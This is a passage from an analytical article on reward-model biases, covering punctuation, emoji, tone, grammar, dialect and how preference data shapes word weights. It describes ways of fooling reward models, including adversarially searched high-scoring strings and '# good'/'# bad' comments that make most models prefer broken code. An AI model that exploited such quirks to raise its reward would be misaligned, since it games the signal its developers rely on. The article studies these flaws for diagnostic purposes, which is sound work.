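| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Language model trained as a critic | 97.3% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Network trained to compare two answers | 70.5% | 64.3% | 47.8% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Chat model whose probabilities imply a reward | 26.5% | 72.0% | 21.0% |
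| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model that combines several scores | 55.0% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Bradley-Terry reward model | 15.0% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Bradley-Terry reward model | 28.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |

Only the last three are reward models in the strict sense, meaning they score one answer at a time. All three usually scored the answer without exclamation marks higher. Two of them also gave lower scores to answers with emoji, and the third was close to neutral. The strong preference for exclamation marks and emoji came from models that compare two answers, including GPT-4.

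Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as biased towards every pattern except emoji and exclamation marks. But by their own standard of 50%, a win rate of 15% is a strong bias against emoji. Careless editing also seems unlikely to explain the results for exclamation marks. If removing the marks left some sentences without closing punctuation, the edited versions should have looked worse, yet these three models still favoured them.

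ArmoRM was also one of the ten models in the Oxford study. As a group, those models scored emotional words highest, but when ArmoRM scored full answers, it gave the less emphatic version a higher score about two-thirds of the time. Its ranking of single words would have poorly predicted how it scores enthusiastic punctuation.

A more recent result seems to contradict this. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) divided RewardBench's test pairs by whether the better answer had more or fewer exclamation marks than the worse one. If a model favours exclamation marks, it should make more mistakes when the better answer has fewer of them. All three models it tested did. The two-billion-parameter model behind the "miraculous" ranking was right 94.3% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 85.6%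 when it had fewer. The figures were 97.9% and 90.7% for a 70-billion-parameter model, and 90.8% and 71.1% for FsfairX.

So FsfairX appears to favour exclamation marks in one study and penalise them in the other, probably because Shinoda and colleagues compared natural answers, which differ in many ways besides punctuation. FsfairX also does much worse when the better answer is the shorter one. Subtracting a simple length penalty from its scores raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 77.3% on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks. The penalty doesn't depend on punctuation, so length must explain at least part of the gap. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 141 and 97 pairs, so chance may have had a sizeable effect too.

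The controlled test is better evidence of the effect of exclamation marks themselves, but it dates from 2024 and covers only three reward models in the strict sense. Newer work often assumes the direction of the bias. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, includes "Emoji / exclamation" among its attributes and describes it as a preference for decorative or emphatic markers. The three models in the 2024 test would need the opposite correction for exclamation marks.

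### Full answers in a different tone

An answer can be warm without exclamation marks, and people do seem to like warmth. In Arena's votes, some of the advantage of very positive answers over neutral ones comes from their length and formatting. According to coefficients published by LMArena, the gap between the two tones was 0.088 when the regression included only tone and emoji, and 0.054, about three fifths as large, when it also included length and formatting. People differ in the tone they want. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can adapt to different users, includes a stated preference for warm, friendly and encouraging responses. For someone with that preference, a higher score for a warm answer is correct.

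A test for affective bias therefore needs pairs in which one answer is better regardless of tone. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues built such pairs from 500 pairs of answers that people had already judged, leaving out those with very unequal lengths. A language model removed the emotional tone from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing the rest of the content as little as possible. A stronger language model then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept the 397 in which it still rated the originally preferred answer higher.

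The study measured bias as the share of a model's correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting. This share ranged from 4.7% to 14.9% across seven reward models, all with about eight billion parameters. The two newest Skywork models were the least sensitive, at 4.7% and 6.5%. An older Skywork model was the most sensitive, and a model from the developer of the "miraculous" model scored 12.4%. Both were among the Oxford ten.

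This is the clearest evidence that emotional tone can mislead reward models in ordinary answers, but the effect is modest. The lowest rate corresponds to about 15 changed verdicts and the highest to about 45. Attractive formatting and extra length were much more effective on the same models. Formatting changed 20% to 50% of the correct verdicts, and length changed 12% to 38%. For every model, tone was among the three least effective of the nine changes the researchers tried.

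Reward models were not unusually sensitive to tone either. Among the chatbots that Zhou and colleagues used as judges, Kimi-K2 changed 3.0% of its correct verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 5.5%, but the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 22.3%. Prometheus, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained specifically to evaluate answers, changed more than half.

Even the modest figures for reward models may be too high, since some close decisions would probably flip after a paraphrase that left the tone alone. Paraphrasing the same pairs this way would show how many. Zhou and colleagues do report that the average score gap between the better and worse answers shrank for every reward model after the changes, but that result combines all the kinds of change they tested. The rewriting also altered both answers at once, so a flipped decision doesn't show whether the model rewarded the emotional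 answer or penalised the flat one.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with four and eight billion parameters and, during training, neutralised surface features, including tone, in the preferred answer only. They used fixed rules and simple substitutions, which are less likely than a language model to improve or damage an answer by accident. Several kinds of change considerably shifted the gap in reward between the two answers and sometimes reversed the preference. However, the reported improvements in accuracy come from treating tone together with formatting, verbosity and stock expressions, so we can't tell how much tone contributed.

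*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes a feature inside a reward model that is active on text offering guidance, encouragement and support, and that raises the score. One of the passages that activate it ends with "Take care!", and another invites the user to come back for more help or just to chat. The feature seems to reward warmth, but its description also mentions giving information, so it may respond to useful advice as much as to a friendly tone. The two often occur together in answers that people prefer.

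## Do reward models favour ungrammatical wording over correct forms?

The published evidence doesn't show that reward models generally favour ungrammatical wording, and most tests on full answers suggest they favour correct forms. The idea comes from Christian and colleagues' example of "miraculous" and "miracle", which the small model scored only 0.016 apart.

That gap is a single rounding step, and the model's number format probably explains its size. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4, 1/32 apart between 4 and 8, and 1/16 apart between 8 and 16. The published scores for this model match this spacing. Those above 4 are multiples of 1/32 and those near −9 are multiples of 1/16, so the researchers almost certainly ran the model in bfloat16.

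The network rounds its intermediate results as well as its final one, and those errors can add up, so a more precise run could well put "miracle" first. If rounding happened only at the last step, the exact gap would lie between 0 and 2/64, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 50% to 50.8%.

Capital letters make a bigger difference than this. The table compares scores for forms of the same word in the small model and in the three-billion-parameter model from the same developer. Where the vocabulary has two tokens for a form, with and without a leading space, the table shows the higher score.

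| Model and word | Lower case | First letter capital | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, "love" | 4.344 | 4.281 | 4.562 |
| 2 billion parameters, "wonder" | 4.094 | 4.188 | 4.031 |
| 3 billion parameters, "love" | 2.281 | 2.672 | 3.250 |

In the small model, "LOVE" scores 0.281 higher than "Love", which corresponds to a predicted preference of 57% and is 18 times the 0.016 gap between "miraculous" and "miracle". In the larger model, "LOVE" scores 0.97 higher than "love", a predicted preference of 72%. The models don't consistently reward emphasis, since "WONDER" scored lowest of the three forms of that word. Because capitals alone can change scores this much, a gap of 0.016 is not evidence of any preference about grammar.

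The rest of the ranking suggests that part of speech does matter, with nouns favoured as expected. "Miraculous" is the only clear adjective among the small model's top tokens, and the others can all be read as nouns. The larger model's published top tokens include no clear adjectives. The small model's vocabulary almost certainly includes "wonderful", and because the search was exhaustive, "wonderful" can't have scored above the last word on the list, "miracle". So "wonder" in lower case scored at least 0.23 higher than "wonderful", which corresponds to a predicted preference of at least 56% for the noun.

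That comparison has its own weakness. "Wonder" is a noun and "wonderful" is an adjective, so "wonder" may score higher because a noun makes more sense as an answer, regardless of what the model has learned about grammar. Still, looking only at "wonder" and "wonderful" would lead to the opposite conclusion from looking only at "miracle" and "miraculous".

### Ungrammatical strings with high scores

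Christian and colleagues' gradient search for longer answers appears to give stronger evidence, because many of the best strings it found for the same small model are ungrammatical.

For the question "What is the best thing ever?", one search started from a row of x's and reached a score of 9.68. The resulting string describes itself as the "Ultimate answer" and ends with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another search started from three ordinary sentences explaining that the question is subjective, and reached 9.34. Its final string contains "It lives" followed by "subjective", and ends with "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss".

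These strings show that ungrammatical text can score highly in this model, but not that bad grammar raised the score. The search would probably have produced ungrammatical strings anyway, because it selects strings only by their reward, and only a tiny share of the roughly $10^{54}$ possible ten-token strings are English sentences. It also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't repair a sentence by adding a missing word.

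Suppose the model gave every grammatical string an extra point. The search could still produce a result that looks just like the published one. It could settle on an ungrammatical string that scores 9.68, even if a corrected version would score 10.68, because reaching the corrected version might take several swaps that lower the score at first.

A test for this preference would compare each string's score with that of a corrected version. "Keep its imperfections beautiful", for example, differs from the original phrase by one word. Another version could keep all the content words and add only what the grammar needs. If the corrected strings scored lower on average, that would suggest the model favours the errors. The second search started from grammatical sentences, which could serve as a rough comparison, but the published table gives only the final score. Even with the starting score, the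 comparison would be poor, because the search also added "congratulations" and "bliss".

The lowest-scoring strings are ungrammatical too. For the same question, the search for bad answers reached −16.97 with a jumble of code fragments. One of these searches started from high-scoring words, including "miraculous", and lowered the score to −16.25. A lack of grammar therefore can't explain why some strings score high and others low. The obvious difference is that the high-scoring strings contain warm words and friendly phrases.

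Emoji and other symbols may also affect scores. Christian and colleagues note that emoji are common in the highest-scoring strings. For the one-word question about the greatest thing, the best single word scored 4.56, while "LOVE" with a symbol beside it scored 9.05, a difference nearly 300 times the gap between "miraculous" and "miracle". Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed emoji from full answers, two of their three reward models in the strict sense usually gave the version without emoji a higher score. The results for strings may therefore reflect how this model handles strange, very short inputs more than how it scores ordinary prose.

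The researchers suggest that the ungrammatical results probably reflect a difference between the reward model and the assistant trained with it. An assistant starts out writing fluently and the KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point, whereas the search had no such constraint.

### Insensitivity and preference

A reward model that ignores grammar is different from one that likes mistakes. For a correct answer and a version of it with an error, let

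$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{correct}}) - r(x, y_{\text{error}})$$

If $\Delta$ is positive on average, the model penalises errors. If it is close to zero for nearly every pair, the model is insensitive to them. The model favours ungrammatical wording only if the average is negative. In training, a model that favours errors would push the policy towards them, while an insensitive one would not discourage them.

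If a reward model ignores part of speech, other properties such as emotional force or frequency decide the ranking, and the wrong form will outrank the correct one in many pairs. Selecting only those pairs can make this insensitivity look like a preference for errors. A tie between "miraculous" and "miracle" fits insensitivity better than preference, though one tie can't establish either.

The follow-up study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* does argue for insensitivity. Its main analysis, which used only nouns, found that reward models built on Llama rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma do, and that the Gemma-based models rank words about relationships higher. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis with verbs and adjectives included, using the scores from the original ten-model study. Their full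 word list has 963 entries, 162 of them nouns, but the repeat analysis could use only words that are single tokens.

The pattern was similar, which they took as a sign that reward models are not sensitive to grammatical features. They cautioned that the repeat analysis covered only two prompts, too few for statistical inference.

Another problem with the inference is that the analysis compares two families of models, so a penalty for wrong parts of speech would largely cancel out if both families applied it. If a Llama-based model gives "success" 3 points, a Gemma-based one gives it 2, and both take off a point for the adjective "successful", then the adjective scores 2 and 1, and the gap is still one point. The study used ranks, but much the same reasoning applies. Its result is therefore compatible with complete insensitivity to parts of speech, but also with a sizeable penalty that all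 ten models share.

Elsewhere in the appendices, the researchers state that reward models are less sensitive than language models to grammatical correctness and style, citing their earlier study. This is plausible. A language model learns to predict the next word, and much of that task is determining whether a noun or an adjective fits. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers, and if both answers are nearly always grammatical, the comparisons contain little information about grammar. But the earlier study did not measure this sensitivity directly, and its evidence is mainly the "miraculous" example and the strings from the gradient search.

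A direct test would be cheap. Take a noun $n$ and a related adjective $a$, such as "joy" and "joyful". Score both after a prompt $N$ that calls for a noun, then after a prompt $A$ that calls for an adjective, such as "In one word, how would you describe the greatest thing ever?" The model's sensitivity to part of speech is then

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(r(N,n) - r(N,a)\big) + \big(r(A,a) - r(A,n)\big)\Big]$$

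If the model gives "joyful" more points than "joy" whatever the prompt, those extra points lower the first difference and raise the second by the same amount, so they cancel. $G$ therefore measures how much the score depends on using the form that the prompt calls for. Averaged over a few hundred pairs of words, it would be positive for a model that favours the right form, near zero for one that is insensitive to the form, and negative for one that favours the wrong form. Neither of the Oxford studies includes such a comparison.

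### Errors in full answers

The most direct evidence on full answers comes from Wang and colleagues' search for biases, in which spelling errors and doubled words both lowered the reward. The drops correspond to predicted preferences of about 60% and 68% for the clean versions. Extra spaces raised the reward, but they affect layout, not word forms. These results are averages from one model, and a misspelling is not the same as a wrong part of speech. Still, if the model preferred errors, spelling errors and doubled words would have raised the reward.

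Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) also tested a larger set of reward models on text with errors in it. In *reWordBench*, they altered the preference pairs of the RewardBench test in 28 ways, from paraphrasing to scrambling letters, and checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Seven of the models they tested were reward models in the strict sense, and six of those were also among the Oxford ten.

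Some of the alterations imitate careless typing. One replaces a letter in about 30% of the words with its neighbour on the keyboard, so that "ocean" becomes "pcean" and "sharks" becomes "syarks". Another deletes a letter from the same share of words. A third removes one word from the prompt and one from each answer, which often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, such as "Dolphin shark." for "Dolphin and shark." The table shows the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly. It excludes mathematics and programming questions.

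| Reward model | Original text | One word missing | Missing letters | Keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| GRM, 8 billion | 90% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| Skywork v0.2, 8 billion | 91% | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| URM, 8 billion | 85% | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| QRM, 8 billion | 75% | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 88% | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| Skywork v0.2, 27 billion | 83% | 79% | 72% | 66% |

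Most of the models performed fairly well given how many words were damaged. The largest model performed worst. QRM's ranking improved, which is hard to explain except as a quirk of that model.

We can't tell from these figures whether errors raise or lower a score, because both answers contain the same kind of error. If a model took two points off each, its ranking and accuracy would not change. URM's steady 85% could mean that it ignores typing errors or that it penalises both answers about equally. Wu and colleagues also found that some alterations changed the scores drastically but hardly affected accuracy, so a stable ranking doesn't show that a model is insensitive to them. The prompts contain errors too, so a model may rank answers badly because it has misread the question.

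Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the prompt and the answers into different but grammatical wording. The accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 91% to 75% with paraphrasing, and to 87% with keyboard errors. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than keyboard errors did in at least five of the seven models. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning or quality of an answer, so part of the drop could be legitimate. But the result is consistent with these models depending heavily on particular wording, whether or not it is grammatical.

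The study's most extreme result came from adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one in Python questions. Comments do not affect how a program runs, but accuracy fell from 96% to 10% in the three-billion-parameter GRM model and from 93% to 22% in the smaller Skywork model. Six of the seven models ended below 40%, so they usually preferred the faulty program.

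When both programs carried the comment "# bad", six of the seven models ranked at least 88% of the pairs correctly. The errors therefore came from the contrast between a positive and a negative word, which outweighed the difference between working and broken code, rather than from the mere presence of comments. The preference is partly defensible, because a user might reasonably distrust an answer that oddly labels its own code as bad. It is still a much clearer case of wording outweighing correctness than "miraculous", but it has nothing to do with grammar.

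### Dialect and error

Text can depart from textbook English without containing mistakes. African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. One rule lets speakers leave out "is" in certain positions, as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A reward model that lowers the score of a sentence for this omission shows lexical bias as defined here, because the omission makes the answer no worse.

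Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 models for this. Five of them are chat models whose probabilities imply a reward, and none is among the Oxford ten. The researchers took 1,843 pairs from RewardBench, excluding programming questions, and used fixed rules to convert them from White Mainstream English (often called standard American English) into African American Language. Ten of the rules change grammar, and ten change spelling to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked the rules in earlier work.

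All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions. The effect sizes, which divide the average difference by its spread, ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The models were also somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad ones in the dialect. Their accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. For example, one model correctly favoured a refusal to reveal someone's phone PIN in the mainstream version, but in the dialect it favoured the answer that revealed the PIN.

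If the models generally favoured nonstandard forms, the result would have been the opposite. But the rule-based text is a somewhat unfair sample of the dialect. The earlier raters gave the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One converted answer includes a request to "uploat" some test results, which most readers would take for a typing error. So the models may be penalising unusual spellings as well as the dialect's grammar. The study doesn't report separate scores for the two sets of rules.

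Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs, mostly from Twitter, in which people had written both versions. On these pairs, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. Three of the chat models preferred the dialect most strongly, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 0.65. Among the networks that output a score directly, no effect was larger than 0.33 in either direction.

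This makes it doubtful that reward models score the dialect lower in every setting. However, the second set is less like what the models were trained to score, because the texts are social media posts and transcribed speech rather than answers, and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt. The researchers also estimated on a continuous scale how closely each text resembles African American Language, and nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to the texts that resembled it most. The rule-based pairs are in the right format but, unlike the human-written pairs, are partly unnatural. Natural answers to real prompts, written by speakers of the dialect, would be better evidence than either set.

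In a final experiment, the researchers varied the dialect of the prompt. A reward model that had learned to match the user's way of writing should prefer a reply in African American Language when the prompt uses it. All 17 models still scored the mainstream reply higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85, although these tests again relied on the rule-based text.

It is less clear that a preference for replies in standard American English goes against what users want. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard American English. Scoring the standard reply higher would accurately reflect those speakers' preferences, but it would not justify scoring their own writing lower.

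## How do human comparisons teach a reward model to value words?

A reward model learns about words only from which answers people chose, not from their reasons. If a model scores enthusiastic answers higher, its raters may have liked enthusiasm, or they may have cared only about accuracy and chosen enthusiastic answers that happened to be more accurate. Training can't fully separate these explanations, as a short calculation shows.

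### Liking a feature, or only seeing it win

Take 1,000 preference pairs in which one answer is enthusiastic and the other is plain, and suppose that raters choose the enthusiastic one in 600 of them. Assume for now that the reward model can detect nothing else about the answers, so all it can do is add a weight $w$ to the score of an enthusiastic one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted preference for the enthusiastic answer is $\sigma(w)$, and training minimises

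$$-600\,\log\sigma(w) - 400\,\log\big(1-\sigma(w)\big)$$

The minimum lies where $\sigma(w) = 0.6$, so

$$w = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41$$

Pairs in which both answers are enthusiastic, or neither is, have no effect on $w$, because it cancels out of the difference in scores.

Now suppose that raters don't care about enthusiasm at all. They pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time, and the enthusiastic answer is the more accurate one in 70% of the pairs. The enthusiastic answer then wins

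$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

of the comparisons. A reward model that can't judge accuracy gives enthusiasm a weight of $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, which by coincidence is also 0.66. That is more than enthusiasm earned from raters who liked it.

A model that always identified the more accurate answer would give enthusiasm no weight. The table shows the results for models that identify it only some of the time, assuming their mistakes are unrelated to enthusiasm.

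| How often the model recognises the more accurate answer | Weight on enthusiasm |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 |

At 90%, the weight is the same as the one from raters who liked enthusiasm for its own sake, so we can't tell from the weight alone where it came from. Enthusiasm is also a fair clue for the model to use, since enthusiastic answers in these data are more accurate on average. The model goes wrong when an answer is enthusiastic but inaccurate.

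Asking people to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in enthusiasm can show whether they like enthusiasm itself or only the accuracy that tends to accompany it. Raters who like enthusiasm would choose the enthusiastic version 60% of the time, while raters who care only about accuracy would choose each version equally often. The reward model would score the enthusiastic version higher in both cases.

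### What raters like

Votes on Arena seem to reflect both taste and association, since the advantage of very positive answers shrank but didn't disappear when LMArena's regression included length and formatting. In an older set of Arena votes, Zhang and colleagues found an affirmative tone in 7.3% of the preferred answers and 6.5% of the others. If the tones of the two answers in a pair are unrelated, the affirmative answer won about 53% of the pairs in which only one answer was affirmative, which corresponds to a weight of 0.13. These raw percentages don't adjust for other qualities of the affirmative answers, so some of that small advantage may also come from those qualities.

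In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward looked for words that learning from human feedback may have promoted. They had two versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and the other was the assistant that Meta made from it, partly with direct preference optimisation. The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 124.9 and 4.3.

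Other steps in making the assistant could have contributed to these differences, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer such words. They had the assistant write thousands of versions of 50 abstracts and discarded those with notorious words such as "realm" and "groundbreaking". From the rest, they selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length in which one version contained far more of the promoted words. Technology companies often hire their raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 90% of their 400 participants from Africa.

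After the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants preferred the version with more of the promoted words in 52.4% of these ratings ($\chi^2 = 9.4$, $p < 0.01$), which corresponds to a weight of 0.10. The chi-square test treats all the ratings as independent, so it can't rule out that a few of the 30 pairs account for the result. The assistant wrote the two versions separately, so they probably differ in more than these words.

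An individual rater would hardly notice such a slight preference, but a reward model could learn it. In a sample of about 1,700 pairs, only 2% of the roughly 80,000 in the Skywork data, a share of 52.4% is already two standard errors above an even split.

Raters may also have a more general preference for familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias, explains it using well-established findings in cognitive psychology, and reports that it appears in existing preference datasets. According to the summary of this work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour the response that a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that estimated people's preferences perfectly would therefore have the same bias.

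One simple way to write this down is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $p$ is the base model's probability of writing it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for familiar text. With an invented value of 0.1 for $\alpha$, an answer that is ten times as probable as an equally good one scores 0.23 higher, a predicted preference of 56%.

This could help explain why the reward models tested by Christian and colleagues tended to give more common words higher scores. Raters who favour familiar wording would produce this tendency even if none of it came from the base model.

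It is hard to say how much of the preference for familiar text is a bias, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or coherence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and cites work in which quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. The paper itself finds that training after the base stage makes a language model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model prefers predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is some evidence that such training doesn't instil a strong preference for familiar text, although a reward model could behave differently.

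Typicality also doesn't easily explain the results for "nuanced" and similar words. The base model rarely used them, yet people slightly preferred the abstracts that contained more of them. Raters could still prefer familiar text overall, because an abstract can be predictable as a whole and contain a few unusual words. But that preference can't fully explain which words they like.

### What comes along with good answers

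Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to separating taste from association, because they examined natural training pairs as well as counterfactual pairs. They studied length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each answer, a language model first wrote a version with more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Because the model produced both versions in a pair, its style is less likely to explain a difference in score.

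To see whether the training data could explain why the reward models so often disagreed with people, the researchers looked at 2,500 of the Skywork pairs the models had learned from. When only one answer was in list form, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else about the answers were visible, these shares would give weights of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

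Bharadwaj and colleagues then took the difference in a feature between the two answers in each pair and correlated it with which answer won. On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation over the five features was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's. They conclude that reward models may turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

Some of this apparent exaggeration comes from counting wins. A model with a weight of 0.18 on jargon would give the jargon version the higher score in *every* pair that differed in nothing else, while predicting that only 54.4% of raters would agree. A small, accurate weight can therefore make a model favor or disfavor a feature in almost every comparison. Counting wins doesn't explain why the correlations have opposite signs, though, with people on average leaning slightly against the features and the reward model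 leaning towards them.

Reward models seem to prefer lists mostly because people do. People favoured lists in the training data, and favoured them more clearly when structure was the main difference between two answers. The reward models mostly agreed with them. The preference for jargon looks more like a learned association. Answers with more jargon won slightly more than half of the natural comparisons, but people were less favourable to jargon in the counterfactual pairs, where the reward models disagreed with them more than half the time. Perhaps knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms, and the models learned to reward the terms.

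Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that raters notice a feature more when it is isolated than when it occurs with many others in a natural answer. The raters were also different people. Those who judged the jargon pairs lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and mostly saw answers to short, general questions, where technical language may be less welcome than in the varied training data.

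There is some causal evidence that the pairs affect how reward models value words. When the researchers trained the models further on added pairs in which the rejected answer contained extra jargon, the models' disagreement with people over jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points.

The closest evidence on emotional tone comes from Zhang and colleagues, who counted features in the training data of two of the models they tested, the reward model FsfairX and the chat model Zephyr. The last column repeats how often each model favoured the version with the feature in their controlled test.

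| Model | Feature | In preferred training answers | In rejected training answers | Model favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Exclamation marks | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Zephyr | Exclamation marks | 22.5% | 24.0% | 72.0% |
| Zephyr | Affirmative tone | 10.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |

In three of the four rows, the model's preference matches the direction of the imbalance in its data. The exception is Zephyr's preference for exclamation marks, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues still describe this preference as consistent with the training data.

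The size of the imbalance is even less informative than its direction. FsfairX strongly penalizes exclamation marks, although the imbalance in its data is only half a percentage point. This could happen if the weight is small but consistent, or if the marks are associated with something else that raters disliked. Simple counts of a feature in chosen and rejected answers are therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will treat it.

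### How few pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues also planted a bias to see how much data it takes to create one. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, and kept about 71,600 pairs with a clear gap in quality. They removed answers that contained the formatting being tested, either bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained reward models on different mixtures of this data, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant, and tested each model on 200 controlled pairs.

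| Share of added pairs | Model favours bold text | Model favours lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Adding the smallest set of pairs, at most about 100, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Even without added pairs, the model slightly preferred bold text, although its preference data contained none. With 200 test pairs, that preference is only just outside the range expected by chance, but it may come from the assistant the researchers started from.

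The calculation for enthusiasm helps explain how under 1% of the data can do this. Only pairs that differ in a feature affect its weight. After the researchers removed the lists, the added pairs were the only ones in which one response had a list and the other didn't, and the response with the list was always the preferred one. Because $\ln(1/0)$ is infinite, the formula has no finite solution, and the weight keeps growing until training stops.

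Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment only on formatting, not on words or tone, but rare words are in a similar position in ordinary preference data. Suppose that 10,000 different words each appear in exactly five pairs, always in only one of the two answers, and that none of them affects the raters. By chance, about 300 of these words would be in the chosen answer all five times, and about 300 others would be in the rejected answer every time. A reward model could learn a bonus or a penalty for some of these words even though the raters had no preference about them. The real effect is probably weaker than this suggests, because networks don't keep a separate weight for each word and developers often train for only a single pass through the data. But it could still cause odd scores for words such as "sonder".

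### The first words of an answer

Greetings, compliments and expressions of enthusiasm often come at the start of an answer, so it matters how much a reward model can learn from the opening. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off each answer in the Skywork data after a fixed share of its tokens, trained two-billion-parameter reward models on the shortened answers, and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

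| Share of each answer kept | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.7% | 70.4% | 82.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| 50% | 73.2% | 71.1% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 69.7% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 76.4% |
| 25% | 59.8% | 67.3% | 80.3% | 74.5% | 69.9% |

When trained on only the first 40% of each answer in the Skywork data, the model was about as accurate overall as when trained on full answers. Qi and colleagues conclude that the difference between chosen and rejected answers is often concentrated in the early tokens. But accuracy fell by about ten points on ordinary chat, which was offset by a similar rise on reasoning. The later parts of the answers therefore did help with chat, where one would most expect tone to matter. With UltraFeedback, however, accuracy on chat was slightly higher after training on 40% of each answer than on all of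 it.

Much shorter openings are also informative. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, average accuracy was 88% with full answers and 70.5% with only the first tenth, which averages about 19 words. Guessing would give 50%. *Shallow Preference Signals* reports that information about preferences is similarly concentrated near the start of responses that people wrote, so the pattern isn't just a side effect of language models producing text one token at a time.

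None of this shows that the early signal consists of tone or stock phrases. In Qi and colleagues' example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, the first sentence of each answer gives the number, so a reader can tell immediately which answer is right. Cutting every answer to the same fraction of its length also leaves the longer answer longer, so a reward model could still use length as a clue. A better test would keep the same number of tokens from every answer and remove the opening pleasantries from half of the pairs. If accuracy fell without the pleasantries, the model must have been using them.

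### Words that appear in rejected answers

A word can also score low because of the text it appears in. Christian and colleagues suspect that this happens to words for minority groups, which often appear in the unsafe answers that raters reject. Suppose that exactly one answer in each of 125 pairs contains a word, and that raters reject that answer in 100 of the pairs. The word's weight would be $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, even if every rater objected only to the insult around it.

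Similar errors are well documented in software that detects hate speech. Christian and colleagues cite classifiers that flagged harmless text containing words such as "Muslim" or "mosque", because these words appeared mostly in hostile contexts in the training examples.

One of their results fits this explanation. In the gradient search on the two-billion-parameter model, the word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring strings for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. If the model had only learned to treat the word as negative, the word should have scored higher as an answer for the worst thing. The low scores for both questions suggest that the model penalises the mention itself. However, a reward model should give a low score to an answer that names a group of people as the worst thing ever, so that low score isn't a fault. The strings also contained fragments of code, which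 tend to score badly whatever the question is.

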